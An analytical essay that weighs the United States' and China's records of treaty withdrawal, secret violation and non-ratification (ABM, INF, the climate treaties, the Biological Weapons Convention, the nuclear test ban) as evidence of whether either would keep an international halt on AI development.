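The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change does pass the filter. It does not require the United States to cut emissions, but it is the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement and obliges members to report their emissions every year. Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg (2026) report in *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty* that the United States would be the first state to leave it, and that the administration skipped the annual report in 2025, before it had given notice. The case therefore needs two entries, one for the open failure to perform and one for the lawful withdrawal that followed.

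The exits have continued. On 28 September 2026 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which it had joined in 2000, according to the Chinese news outlet Huanqiu.

Washington cited new threats or Russian conduct when it left the two arms treaties, but it gave different reasons in 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's complaints about the 66 bodies, quoted in AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026), included waste, poor management and threats to American sovereignty. A partner in an AI halt could partly address complaints like those about the arms treaties, for example by accepting more inspections, but it could do little about an objection to international supervision itself, because a halt would need a great deal of it.

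#### What happens to the treaty

Organisations and large treaties usually survive an American exit. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) find that withdrawals in general do not end international organisations, although a founding member's departure can hasten their end. When an economically powerful state leaves, the organisation seems more likely to survive, often because it reforms or the state returns. Schmidt argues that a state's exit leads the remaining members to reform the treaty but makes it harder for them to negotiate other treaties with the state that left.

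A withdrawal can do harm even if the treaty survives. The Paris Agreement still exists, but *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) cites a UN assessment that the United States, by abandoning its pledge, has raised the odds of more warming than scientists had previously estimated.

An AI halt would be as vulnerable to losing the United States or China as the ABM Treaty was to losing either of its two parties, however many other members the halt had. The ABM Treaty ended when one party left. The climate treaties can continue in weakened form without the United States because every other country's cuts still help.

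### Is China's short list a sign of reliability?

China's two entries hardly show a pattern. It lawfully let its alliance with the Soviet Union expire after two decades of hostility, giving the year's notice that the treaty required. The second entry is an exit from the Rice Commission, which Schmidt lists as one of only two first exits in his data that broke the treaty's own notice rules (the other was a British exit from an agreement on visas for refugees). He gives no date, and the government on Taiwan held China's seat at the UN until 1971, so Beijing may not have made this exit.

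The People's Republic has not left any major multilateral arms treaty since it took that seat. It remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons, the climate convention and the Paris Agreement. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and China has the better record of staying in agreements that both countries joined.

China never joined most of the arms treaties on the American list. It was not a party to the ABM Treaty or Open Skies, and no treaty has ever capped the number of its nuclear weapons. It belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of the five recognised nuclear powers. Under the Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own target. China therefore has no withdrawals on this record, but it has also made few demanding commitments from which it could withdraw.

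A clean record is stronger evidence of reliability when a state has joined more costly treaties. In an invented example, a reliable state leaves one in twenty of the costly treaties it joins, and an unreliable state leaves one in four. A reliable state that joins four such treaties has an 81% chance (0.95^4) of leaving none, while an unreliable state has a 32% chance (0.75^4). A clean record across four treaties therefore multiplies the odds that the state is reliable by about 2.6. A state that has joined no costly treaties will have a clean record whether or not it is reliable, so its record doesn't change the odds.

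China's position lies somewhere between these two cases. Since 1997 it has accepted the ban on chemical weapons, a real constraint that involves declarations and inspections. But it has never had to decide whether to stay in a treaty that limited its main strategic weapons after a rival had begun to pull ahead. An AI halt might force that decision. China has been willing to back out of looser commitments. In July 2024 it suspended arms-control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, though this broke no treaty.

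A short list of withdrawals may also reflect secret violations. A state that can break a treaty undetected has little reason to accept the embarrassment of leaving it, so a count of withdrawals cannot distinguish that state from one that complies.

I think China's record is mild evidence that it does not leave treaties lightly, and very weak evidence about what it would do under an AI halt. The American record is worse but more informative, because the United States has accepted more limits on its strategic weapons than China has, and we have seen when it abandons those limits.

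### Who can take the United States out

A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting to join a treaty, but in practice can decide alone to leave one. AP notes that the Senate approved the climate convention unanimously in 1992. Trump ordered withdrawal from it without a prior vote of Congress. His memorandum, printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), opens by invoking his authority under the Constitution and laws.

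It is legally unclear whether a US president may withdraw from a treaty alone. The Constitution describes how the United States makes treaties but does not mention leaving them. Taheran (2023), in *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination*, recounts that early presidents usually sought the approval of Congress and that acting alone became normal only gradually.

The Supreme Court has considered once whether a president can end a treaty without Congress. President Carter had ended the defence treaty with Taiwan this way, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Court dismissed the case without deciding who was right. Four justices thought the dispute was political and therefore not one for judges. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought the case had come too early because Congress as a body had not opposed the president.

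Powell's opinion left room for the Court to hear a later case, and Taheran argues that it should hear one in which Congress had forbidden withdrawal from a treaty and the president withdrew anyway. Such a case could now arise over NATO. In 2019 Congress barred the use of government money to leave the alliance, and in 2023 it barred the president from leaving without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested either law in court.

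The US exit from the Open Skies Treaty suggests that a president might not wait for courts to decide whether Congress can restrict a withdrawal. Congress had passed a bill requiring the administration to warn it 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. When Trump signed the bill, he objected that such provisions intruded on the president's exclusive powers, and in May 2020 his administration gave notice without the required warning.

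International law would not help much either. Taheran explains that a notice signed by the president or the secretary of state is normally sufficient for the other parties, even if Congress objects. A treaty partner would be unwise to rely on an American court to keep the United States in an AI halt.

An American exit can also happen quickly. Trump's memorandum told departments to act "as soon as possible", according to *Trump Orders U.S. Withdrawal from International Organizations and Treaties* (McBrien, 2026). The UN had received formal notice of the climate exit by the end of February, about seven weeks after the memorandum. OKDIARIO's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027* reports that the exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, so nearly all the delay comes from the treaty's own notice period. An American president who disliked an AI halt could give notice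 on the first day in office.

China has no stronger domestic check on withdrawal. The Standing Committee of its legislature formally decides whether to end important treaties, but the Communist Party leadership controls that committee. China does change its leaders less often, and without contested elections, so its policy is less likely to reverse on a fixed date.

American treaty policy reverses, increasingly along party lines. Tufts University's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* cites polling in which 67% of Republicans supported leaving the Paris Agreement and 80% of Democrats opposed leaving. The split over the INF Treaty was almost the same. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that 18 members of the House travelled to the UN climate summit in Türkiye in November 2026 to press for renewed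 cooperation, while the United States was outside the Paris Agreement for the second time.

Democratic presidents leave treaties too, as Carter did, but every American exit in the table came under a Republican. An AI halt lasting decades would have to survive presidents of both parties, so it would not be safe just because a Democrat was in office. Suppose each new president had a one-in-five chance of leaving, a number invented for illustration. The chance that the United States would still be in the halt after five presidents would be 0.8^5, or about 33%, even though each president would be likely to stay.

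Rejoining a treaty can be harder than leaving it. President Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement on his own authority, but only parties to the climate convention can belong to the agreement. Freedman and colleagues point out that leaving the convention could therefore make it difficult for a future president to rejoin the agreement.

### Good records and new threats

Governments that are neither careless nor domineering also leave arms treaties. In 2025 five European democracies gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel landmines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did so in June, Finland in July and Poland in August.

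All five had good compliance records. Finland, for example, joined the ban in 2012 and destroyed a stockpile of about a million mines by the end of 2015. There is no public evidence that any of them secretly kept forbidden stocks.

The threat to the five states had changed. All of them border Russia, which had never joined the ban and had used mines on a vast scale after invading Ukraine in 2022. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving because the military danger to NATO's eastern members had grown. Their parliaments and Finland's approved the exits by large majorities. The convention requires a departing state to explain its reasons fully, as Helfer notes, and the reasons in this case were easy to understand.

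Supporters of the ban reasonably replied that, because mines are weapons of war, a promise to give them up is worth little if states keep it only while they feel safe. The drafters had foreseen part of this problem. If a state is at war when its six months' notice runs out, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends. This rule did not stop Ukraine's neighbours, which left while they were still at peace. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave that way, so in 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead, which the text does not provide for.

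These exits do not fit neatly into Bang-Jensen's two categories. The five governments wanted to be free to do something they had sincerely promised not to do. They did not claim that the ban had been wrong, and they were not trying to escape punishment for past violations. Finland's conduct up to 2021 gave every reason to expect it to stay.

That observer would have done better to ask what Finland would do if Russia invaded a neighbour. For an AI halt, the equivalent question is what the United States or China would do if it believed another country, either outside the agreement or cheating within it, was close to building superintelligence. Even a government that had never left a treaty might then leave this one.

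## What a record of secret violations shows

Unlike a withdrawal, a secret violation enters a state's record only if somebody discovers it. A state with no known violations may have kept its treaties, or it may have cheated without being caught.

### How much a clean record is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how large the problem could be. Suppose 20 of every 100 treaty members cheat, and their partners catch 40% of the cheats. The partners catch 8 and miss 12. Those 12 have clean records, as do the 80 honest members, so 12 of the 92 members with clean records, or 13%, are cheats. A government that first put the chance that its partner was cheating at 20%, then watched for years and found nothing, should still put it at 13%.

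If every violation were as visible as a withdrawal, partners would catch all 20 cheats. A clean record would then lower the chance of cheating on that treaty to zero, but the same state might still cheat on another one.

So a clean record is stronger evidence when partners are good at detecting cheating. It lowers the estimated chance of cheating from 20% to about 2% if they catch 90% of cheats, but only to 18% if they catch 10%.

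Accusations need similar care, because a rival may be mistaken or lying. Suppose partners catch 40% of cheats, as before, but also wrongly accuse 5% of honest members. They accuse 8 cheats and 4 honest states, so two-thirds of the accused are guilty. If they wrongly accuse 20% of honest members, they accuse 16 honest states along with the same 8 cheats, so an accused state is probably innocent.

Even real compliance can be misleading evidence. In the 1990s several scholars argued that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that states choose which treaties to make, and usually choose ones that require little of them. They imagined a school board member who counts the mistakes at orchestra concerts in two districts, finds no difference, and concludes that cutting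 rehearsals did no harm. She has overlooked the possibility that orchestras with less practice play easier pieces.

They call a treaty "deep" if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can punish cheating by abandoning the deal for a while. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. But even the threat of abandoning the deal forever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cut gets larger. The exact figures depend on the example's assumptions.

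An AI halt would require a big change in behavior, since it would forbid work that leading companies in both the United States and China are eager to do. Arms treaties are the closest comparison, and there are some well-documented cases of states cheating on them.

### Three violations that came to light

#### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for anything but peaceful or protective purposes, and obliges them to destroy any weapons they already have. The Soviet Union became a party in March 1975, when the convention entered into force, and was violating it from the first day. Its leaders had recently set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that did secret weapons work alongside medical research. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked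 on plague, anthrax and smallpox.

The first outward sign was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 but could not prove its suspicion, and some American scientists found the meat story plausible. In January 1984, the U.S. government first included the matter in a formal report to Congress on Soviet non-compliance, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025).

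The decisive evidence came from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He fled to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. The British and American governments confronted Gorbachev privately the following year but kept quiet in public, partly because they did not want to weaken him while they were negotiating with him on many other issues.

President Yeltsin confirmed the programme's existence in April 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's laboratories, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, while the Russian military sites were still closed to visitors. The U.S. Department of State now believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme and never dismantled it. Russia denies this, and it remains an allegation, whereas the Soviet violation is established because Yeltsin admitted it.

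The convention gave nobody the power to inspect a suspicious laboratory, and Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that it still has no independent inspection body. If Pasechnik had stayed at home, the programme might have remained a suspicion for many more years.

#### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Under the ABM Treaty, each side could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its own territory, facing outwards. The rule was meant to prevent a head start on a national missile defence, which the treaty banned. Large radars take years to build, and one deep inside a country can guide interceptor missiles, so a state that already had the radars could build the rest fairly quickly.

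Around 1979 the Soviet Union began building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. American satellites photographed it in the summer of 1983. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

The Reagan administration said in January 1984 that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later it called the radar a violation without qualification. In 1987 Soviet officials let a group of American congressmen walk around the unfinished buildings, and Gorbachev soon stopped the work. In October 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had plainly violated the treaty. The Soviet Union then dismantled it.

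Washington stayed in the ABM Treaty throughout, but in 1988 it warned that it would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty until Moscow corrected the violation. The radar's purpose was probably less sinister than many Americans had feared. Later Russian accounts suggest that the military wanted it for early warning and built it inland, in breach of one of Moscow's most important treaties, because building on the permafrost further north would have cost more.

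#### Russia's missile under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and after that each side had to rely on its own satellites and intelligence.

The missile in dispute is the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile. Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, gave the fullest public account in November 2018. He said Russia had probably begun developing it in the mid-2000s and started flight tests later that decade. Other American officials put the first tests in 2008.

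According to Coats, Russia exploited an exception in the treaty that let a state test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Either set of tests might have passed as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile, land-based missile with a range the treaty banned.

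American officials reportedly concluded by the end of 2011 that there was a problem. They raised it with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. Russia at first denied knowing which missile they meant. After Washington named the 9M729 in 2017, Russia admitted the missile existed but said its range was under 500 kilometres. In January 2019 Russian officers showed foreign military attachés a launch canister and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres, but the attachés could not verify that by looking at the canister.

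Russia also made three counter-charges. It said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, that the target missiles the United States used in defence tests were of a banned type, and that armed drones counted as land-based cruise missiles. The United States rejected all three.

NATO's members backed the American finding in December 2018, and the Dutch government said its own intelligence confirmed it. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and left on 2 August. Its leaders also complained that the treaty left China free to build the same missiles. Sixteen days after leaving, the United States tested a land-based cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

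No neutral body ever ruled on the 9M729, and Russia has never admitted the violation. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia was firing the missile at his country, and Ukrainian officials said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is not a disinterested witness, but the case is still much stronger than a bare accusation because it rests on several governments' intelligence and on changes in Russia's account. The violation is best recorded as "alleged, with strong evidence".

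#### How long discovery took

| Violation | Forbidden conduct began | Partners suspected it | Strong evidence | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | March 1975, when the convention entered into force | 1979–80, after about 5 years | October 1989, after 14½ years | April 1992, after 17 years |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 1979 | Summer 1983, after about 4 years | The same satellite photographs | October 1989, after about 10 years |
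| Russia's 9M729 missile | About 2008, with the first flight tests | By the end of 2011, after about 3 years | 2013–14, after 5 or 6 years | None |

These times probably understate how long detection takes, because they come only from violations that partners eventually discovered. A violation that has stayed hidden for forty years cannot appear in the table. The three cases are also not a random sample, since all are famous.

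The table also shows that how long a violation stayed hidden depended more on the kind of activity than on its size. The biological programme was enormous, but it stayed hidden for much longer than a single radar because most of it went on inside ordinary-looking institutes. Inspectors detected North Korea's undeclared plutonium within months of their first inspections because they could take samples and analyse them.

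A government that suspects a violation can also be slow to act on it. American officials waited about a year and a half after identifying the problem with the 9M729 missile before raising it with Russia, and then another year before telling the public. They needed to be sure, did not want to reveal how they knew, and still hoped Russia would back down.

### What the United States and China stand accused of

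The State Department makes more public accusations of arms control violations than anyone else, and it also judges its own country's compliance. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires a report by 15 April each year on compliance by the United States and other countries. In the April 2025 edition, which covers 2024, the department found that the United States had complied with all its arms control obligations, as most governments would have found about themselves.

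The report usefully distinguishes a "violation", where Washington has decided that a state broke a binding obligation, from a "compliance concern", where there is reason to suspect a breach but the facts or the law remain uncertain. Both labels are one government's opinion, so a violation by either country remains "alleged" unless a neutral body confirms it or the country admits it. An undeclared activity with a plausible legal purpose should count as a concern.

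#### China

The main charge against China concerns biological weapons. The U.S. Department of State believes that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, with production in Beijing and Lingbao, and that it made weapons from anthrax, plague and several other agents. China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984. If the American dates are right, China continued the programme for a few years after joining.

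But the report dates the known production to before 1972, the year it says China signed. The government in Taiwan signed the convention that year, and Beijing acceded only in 1984, so nothing Beijing produced before then broke a promise it had made under the convention. Whether China complied after acceding is less clear, because the department says it lacks the information to judge whether China destroyed what it had.

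The department is also concerned about current research on toxins, including marine toxins, at Chinese military medical institutions, though such research can also be medical or defensive. China has filed the convention's voluntary annual declarations every year since 1989, but they mention neither this research nor any past weapons programme. In the same report, the department accuses Russia and North Korea of outright violations of the convention, so it chose the weaker word for China deliberately.

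China says it has never had biological weapons. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) presents the country's role in arms control as constructive. An innocent government and a guilty one would both deny having such weapons, so the denial is weak evidence. A declaration that explained the toxin research would be more useful.

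Outsiders have also questioned the American reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* complained that an earlier edition offered little evidence, at a time when the United States was itself abandoning arms agreements. The reports' coverage has also varied. The State Department says it has reported concerns about China's compliance with the convention since 1993, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found that the 2018 edition discussed only Russia's compliance and that the profiles of other countries were new in 2019. The change may reflect new intelligence or only a decision to publish more.

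The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members to supply specialised nuclear equipment to facilities that inspectors cannot visit. American officials said that a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, a part for the machines that enrich uranium, in the mid-1990s. The United States found no evidence that China's leaders had approved the sale and imposed no sanctions. In May 1996 China promised not to help facilities closed to inspectors. The episode suggests that the Chinese government had weak control over its exporters at the time, or perhaps that its leaders allowed the sale.

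#### The United States

The closest American parallel also involves biological weapons. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon planned to make a more potent strain of anthrax. The government confirmed the work and called it defensive, saying it needed to know what an enemy's weapons could do.

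The convention allows defensive research on germs. But it bans weapons designed to deliver them, with no exception for defensive work, and some experts thought the bomblet violated this ban. The United States had not mentioned the projects in its annual declarations. By the standard applied to China's toxin research, this is a compliance concern, and a better documented one, because the United States admitted the facts and only their legality is in dispute.

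In July 2001, a few weeks before those revelations, the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the convention. It argued that inspectors would miss real cheats and expose American secrets. China often cites this refusal when it accuses the United States of hiding something. Refusing inspections doesn't violate the convention, but it leaves American denials as hard to check as Chinese ones.

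Russia's charge about the launchers in Romania deserves more attention than its other two complaints about the INF Treaty. American warships fire cruise missiles from the same type of launcher. The Pentagon said that the version in Romania lacked the software and equipment to do so, but its first missile test after the United States left the treaty used a launcher of this type. No one has shown that the United States put a banned missile in Romania. The legal question was whether a launcher that could be adapted to fire one was itself illegal, and no one with the authority to rule on that question did so.

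The United States also missed its extended 2012 deadline for destroying its chemical weapons and finished only in July 2023. It reported the delays all along, so the lapse was not secret, and international inspectors verified the destruction.

China's main complaint about the United States concerns withdrawal from treaties rather than secret violation. Xinhua's *China slams US for being greatest source of uncertainty* (2026) quotes a Chinese defence spokesman who criticised American withdrawals and "backtracking on commitments". He was responding to an American allegation that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test. China denies the allegation, which concerns a treaty that neither country has ratified. The spokesman is right about the withdrawals, but they do not show that the United States cheats on treaties while it belongs to them.

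#### Comparing the two records

Public evidence does not establish that either country has secretly violated a major arms treaty, though both face unresolved questions about biological weapons. Although the two records look alike, the American one should reassure a partner more, because secrets are harder to keep in the United States.

American journalists expose classified projects, Congress investigates the intelligence agencies, and former officials write memoirs. China has little of this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each country had a 20% chance of cheating, and that outsiders would catch 70% of American cheating but only 30% of Chinese cheating. If neither country had been caught, there would still be a 7% chance that the United States was cheating and a 15% chance that China was. The gap comes entirely from how much outsiders can see, because the example assumes that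 both countries are equally likely to cheat.

Openness also makes the American record look worse in one respect, because more of the country's questionable conduct becomes known. In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin after President Nixon ordered such stocks destroyed. The CIA's director said he had learned of it only that year. A similar Chinese lapse might never have become public.

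That case and the ring magnets both suggest that a president or party leader may sincerely intend to comply with a treaty while an agency or state company violates it. Treaty partners who judge only the leader's sincerity will miss such violations.

### What discovery does to a state's reputation

Downs and Jones (2002) argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that a state has several reputations, so cheating on one treaty should change its partners' expectations only about certain other treaties. The usual theory is that states comply because they fear a violation would damage their reputation everywhere.

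They argue that states break treaties because the burden of complying varies. It rises, for instance, when a recession makes free trade unpopular. A state that gains a lot from a treaty can tolerate a large increase in that burden, but a small increase is enough to make a state cheat if it gains little.

A violation should worry partners about another treaty only if the same sort of shock would make both harder to keep and the state values the other treaty no more than the one it broke. A state may cheat on an agreement it hardly cares about and still keep one it considers vital, but if it cheats on a vital agreement, it will probably cheat on lesser ones exposed to the same pressures.

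Downs and Jones support this with examples but no statistical test. The United States fell behind on its UN dues while it paid its NATO bills, and officials at each organisation judged it by its conduct towards them. American and European governments quarrelled over banana imports while fighting together against Yugoslavia. Downs and Jones accept that partners sometimes punish a violation in an unrelated field, but they see this as pressure on the violator, because a government that really feared another betrayal would cut its cooperation where it was most exposed rather than where the cut would hurt the violator most.

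They treat security as a partial exception, because a major security shock can also disrupt trade and human rights agreements. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, goes much further. He is responding to the legal scholar Andrew Guzman, who measured a violator's loss mainly by the worse terms it would get in future treaties. Guzman concluded that this loss was too small to restrain states when their security was at stake.

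In Blandford's view, partners who catch a state breaking a security commitment conclude that it is dangerous, which is worse than thinking it unreliable. They arm themselves, form alliances against it and withhold informal help such as UN votes or the use of military bases. The treaty matters because it defines in advance what counts as a violation, so when a state commits one, many governments notice at once and find it easier to agree on a response.

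Blandford argues from history that Soviet violations of the Allies' wartime agreements helped the United States build its Cold War alliances, and that the 1930s showed the value of organising a common defence around clear violations of the law. It is hard to separate the effect of the broken promise from the effect of the threatening act, and Blandford concedes that weapons and invasions alarm people whether or not they are illegal. To isolate the effect of illegality, a researcher would need to compare how rivals reacted to these violations with how they reacted to similar military moves that broke no treaty.

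Schmidt's figures on lawful exits cannot fill the gap. Nobody has a comparable list of secret violations, for the obvious reason.

#### What partners did in the three cases

The cases above give some support to both accounts but also pose problems for both. Washington signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 while publicly accusing Moscow of cheating at Krasnoyarsk. It signed the START treaty on strategic weapons in July 1991, almost two years after Pasechnik's defection. In February 2021 it extended New START, eighteen months after leaving the INF Treaty over Russian cheating. All of these were arms agreements with the same partner, so the damage was smaller than even Downs and Jones would predict.

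The United States did ask for more proof of compliance. The INF Treaty allowed inspectors into missile bases, which Moscow had resisted for decades, and START also included inspections. Past cheating made it easier for American sceptics to insist on inspections, though many had wanted them anyway. In this respect, the record fits Guzman's modest prediction that a state with a bad record can still get a deal but has to concede more.

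The aftermath of the INF Treaty fits Blandford's argument better. NATO's members united behind the accusation, and the United States began building missiles like the 9M729, which it had accused Russia of hiding. But both might have happened without the 9M729, because Russia had also seized Crimea in 2014 and the Pentagon wanted such missiles for Asia. The Soviet biological weapons programme fits his argument less well, because the United States did not go back to making germ weapons when it learned of the programme.

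In June 2020 the American arms control envoy Marshall Billingslea listed nine Russian compliance failures for The Washington Times (2020), but said that Russia was complying with New START. Downs and Jones would say that Russia valued that treaty more. A simpler explanation is that New START still had inspections and regular data exchanges, whereas the INF Treaty's inspections had ended years before. If that explanation is right, the best predictor of cheating is whether a state expects to be caught.

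#### Which violations bear on an AI halt

Under the test Downs and Jones propose, a partner should look first for violations of agreements that faced the same pressure as an AI halt, which is the fear that a rival will gain a decisive military lead. The Soviet biological programme is a close match, because Soviet officials suspected that the Americans had kept a secret programme. The ring magnet case is much less similar, since the company apparently just wanted a sale.

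The second condition is less reassuring than it looks. Both superpowers might value an AI halt more than any treaty they have signed, in which case their partners could learn little from an old violation of a less important treaty. But a government would also be more tempted to cheat if it came to believe that secret work could win it a permanent advantage. Nobody knows whether the value placed on the halt or the temptation to cheat would increase more, so a partner would be unwise to dismiss a record of cheating just because the earlier treaty mattered less.

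A change of leader might also make an old violation less relevant. Blandford cites the legal scholar Rachel Brewster, who argues that new governments can repair a state's reputation. Gorbachev seemed a good example, because his government admitted the truth about the Krasnoyarsk radar and tore it down. But Biopreparat was still operating in October 1989, when Shevardnadze made that admission and Pasechnik defected.

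## What refusal to ratify shows, and what it would do to an AI halt

Anyone can check whether a state has ratified a treaty, because the depositary publishes a list of the states that have. It is harder to find out why a state has not ratified. The leader may have signed for show, the legislature may have refused, or the government may be waiting for a rival to ratify first.

### Why states sign and do not ratify

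Some leaders sign a treaty without a workable plan for keeping the promise. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2017), in *No False Promises*, give the example of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which the United States signed although the deep cuts it required had no prospect of political approval at home. Months before negotiators finished the text, the Senate had voted 95–0 against any such deal that exempted developing countries. President Clinton never asked it to approve the protocol. The best evidence that a treaty went unratified for this reason is that, after signing, the leader does not send the text to the legislature, proposes no laws to carry it out, and lets the forbidden conduct continue.

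Deliberate false promises may be rarer than cynics suppose. Hafner-Burton and her colleagues surveyed 95 Americans who had worked on trade policy for an average of 22 years, including former members of Congress and senior officials. The survey described an imaginary trade agreement and varied both the chance that the United States would later default and whether the agreement had formal penalties. Respondents were significantly less willing to join when the chance of default was 50%, and the penalties did not explain their reluctance. But because the agreement was imaginary, they did not face the political pressure to sign that a summit or an election can create.

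When a legislature blocks ratification, there is usually a lost vote or a stalled bill, and the government that signed often keeps complying. A state that is waiting for its rival should ratify soon after the rival does, so this explanation is hard to check until the rival ratifies.

A state may also comply for years without ratifying. Simone notes in *Strong States' Noncompliance, Absence, and Self-Interest* that the United States generally accepts the rules of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as binding, although it is not a party. Partners cannot tell from a state's compliance why it stayed out, but the compliance may matter more to them than the reason.

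A failure to ratify is also stronger evidence of a leader's insincerity in some countries than in others. In an invented example, a treaty partner thinks a foreign leader has a 50% chance of being insincere, and an insincere leader never ratifies. A sincere American president fails 70% of the time, because 34 senators can block a treaty, so a failure raises the chance that the president was insincere only to 59% (0.5 ÷ 0.85). A sincere Chinese leader, whose party controls the legislature, might fail 5% of the time, so a failure would raise the chance of insincerity to 95% (0.5 ÷ 0.525).

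The Chinese figure does not hold if a sincere leader would wait for the United States to ratify first. Sincere and insincere leaders would then behave the same way until it did, so the chance would stay at 50%. Partners face this difficulty with China and the nuclear test ban.

### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. 188 states have signed it and 179 have ratified it, according to Kommersant, but it is still not in force because 44 named states with nuclear technology must all ratify it first. Nine of the 44 have not ratified it. The United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Israel and Iran have only signed it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it.

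#### How the three largest nuclear powers stayed out

Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. The Republican majority held it for two years and then called a vote at short notice. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for it and 51 against, leaving it 19 votes short of the required two-thirds. Opponents doubted that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing them, or catch others who tested in secret. Christopher Ford, then a Senate staffer, recalls in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (2026) that one major worry was "decoupling", which means exploding a bomb inside a large underground cavity to muffle the shock.

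The legislature was the obstacle in 1999, but it no longer fully explains why the United States has not ratified the treaty. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) recounts that George W. Bush did not want the treaty, Barack Obama promised to pursue ratification but never got as far as a vote, and the first Trump administration dropped official support for ratification.

China signed the treaty on the same day as the United States. Its government says it supports the treaty and wants it to enter into force soon. The government sent the text to the national legislature long ago, and it is still under review there, although the Communist Party could end the review at any time. Most observers think China is waiting for the United States to ratify. That would make sense, because China had carried out 45 tests by 1996 and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban binding only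 China would have preserved a large American lead in test data. But China would behave the same way if it wanted to keep the option of testing.

Russia's motive is clearer. It ratified the treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023 to match the American position, according to Kommersant. It remains a signatory. Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* reports Russia's assurance that it will not test as long as the United States does not. Because the treaty was not in force, Russia did not need to use the withdrawal clause or give notice.

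All three countries nevertheless stopped their declared tests. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in July 1996. Each has since observed a voluntary moratorium, at least officially. That is impressive for a treaty that never entered into force. But the United States gave up less than it might seem, because it had data from earlier tests and good computer simulations. A country would give up far more if it stopped developing AI just as the work began to bring benefits.

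#### Has China tested in secret?

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He said China had also prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons of TNT and had used decoupling to hide its activities. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026).

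China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

The treaty's monitoring network already operates and can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. On the day of the accusation, Robert Floyd, head of the treaty's organisation, said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test (CTBTO, 2026). Eleven days later, he said in a second CTBTO statement that it had picked up two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart. They were too weak for anyone to tell the cause from those data alone.

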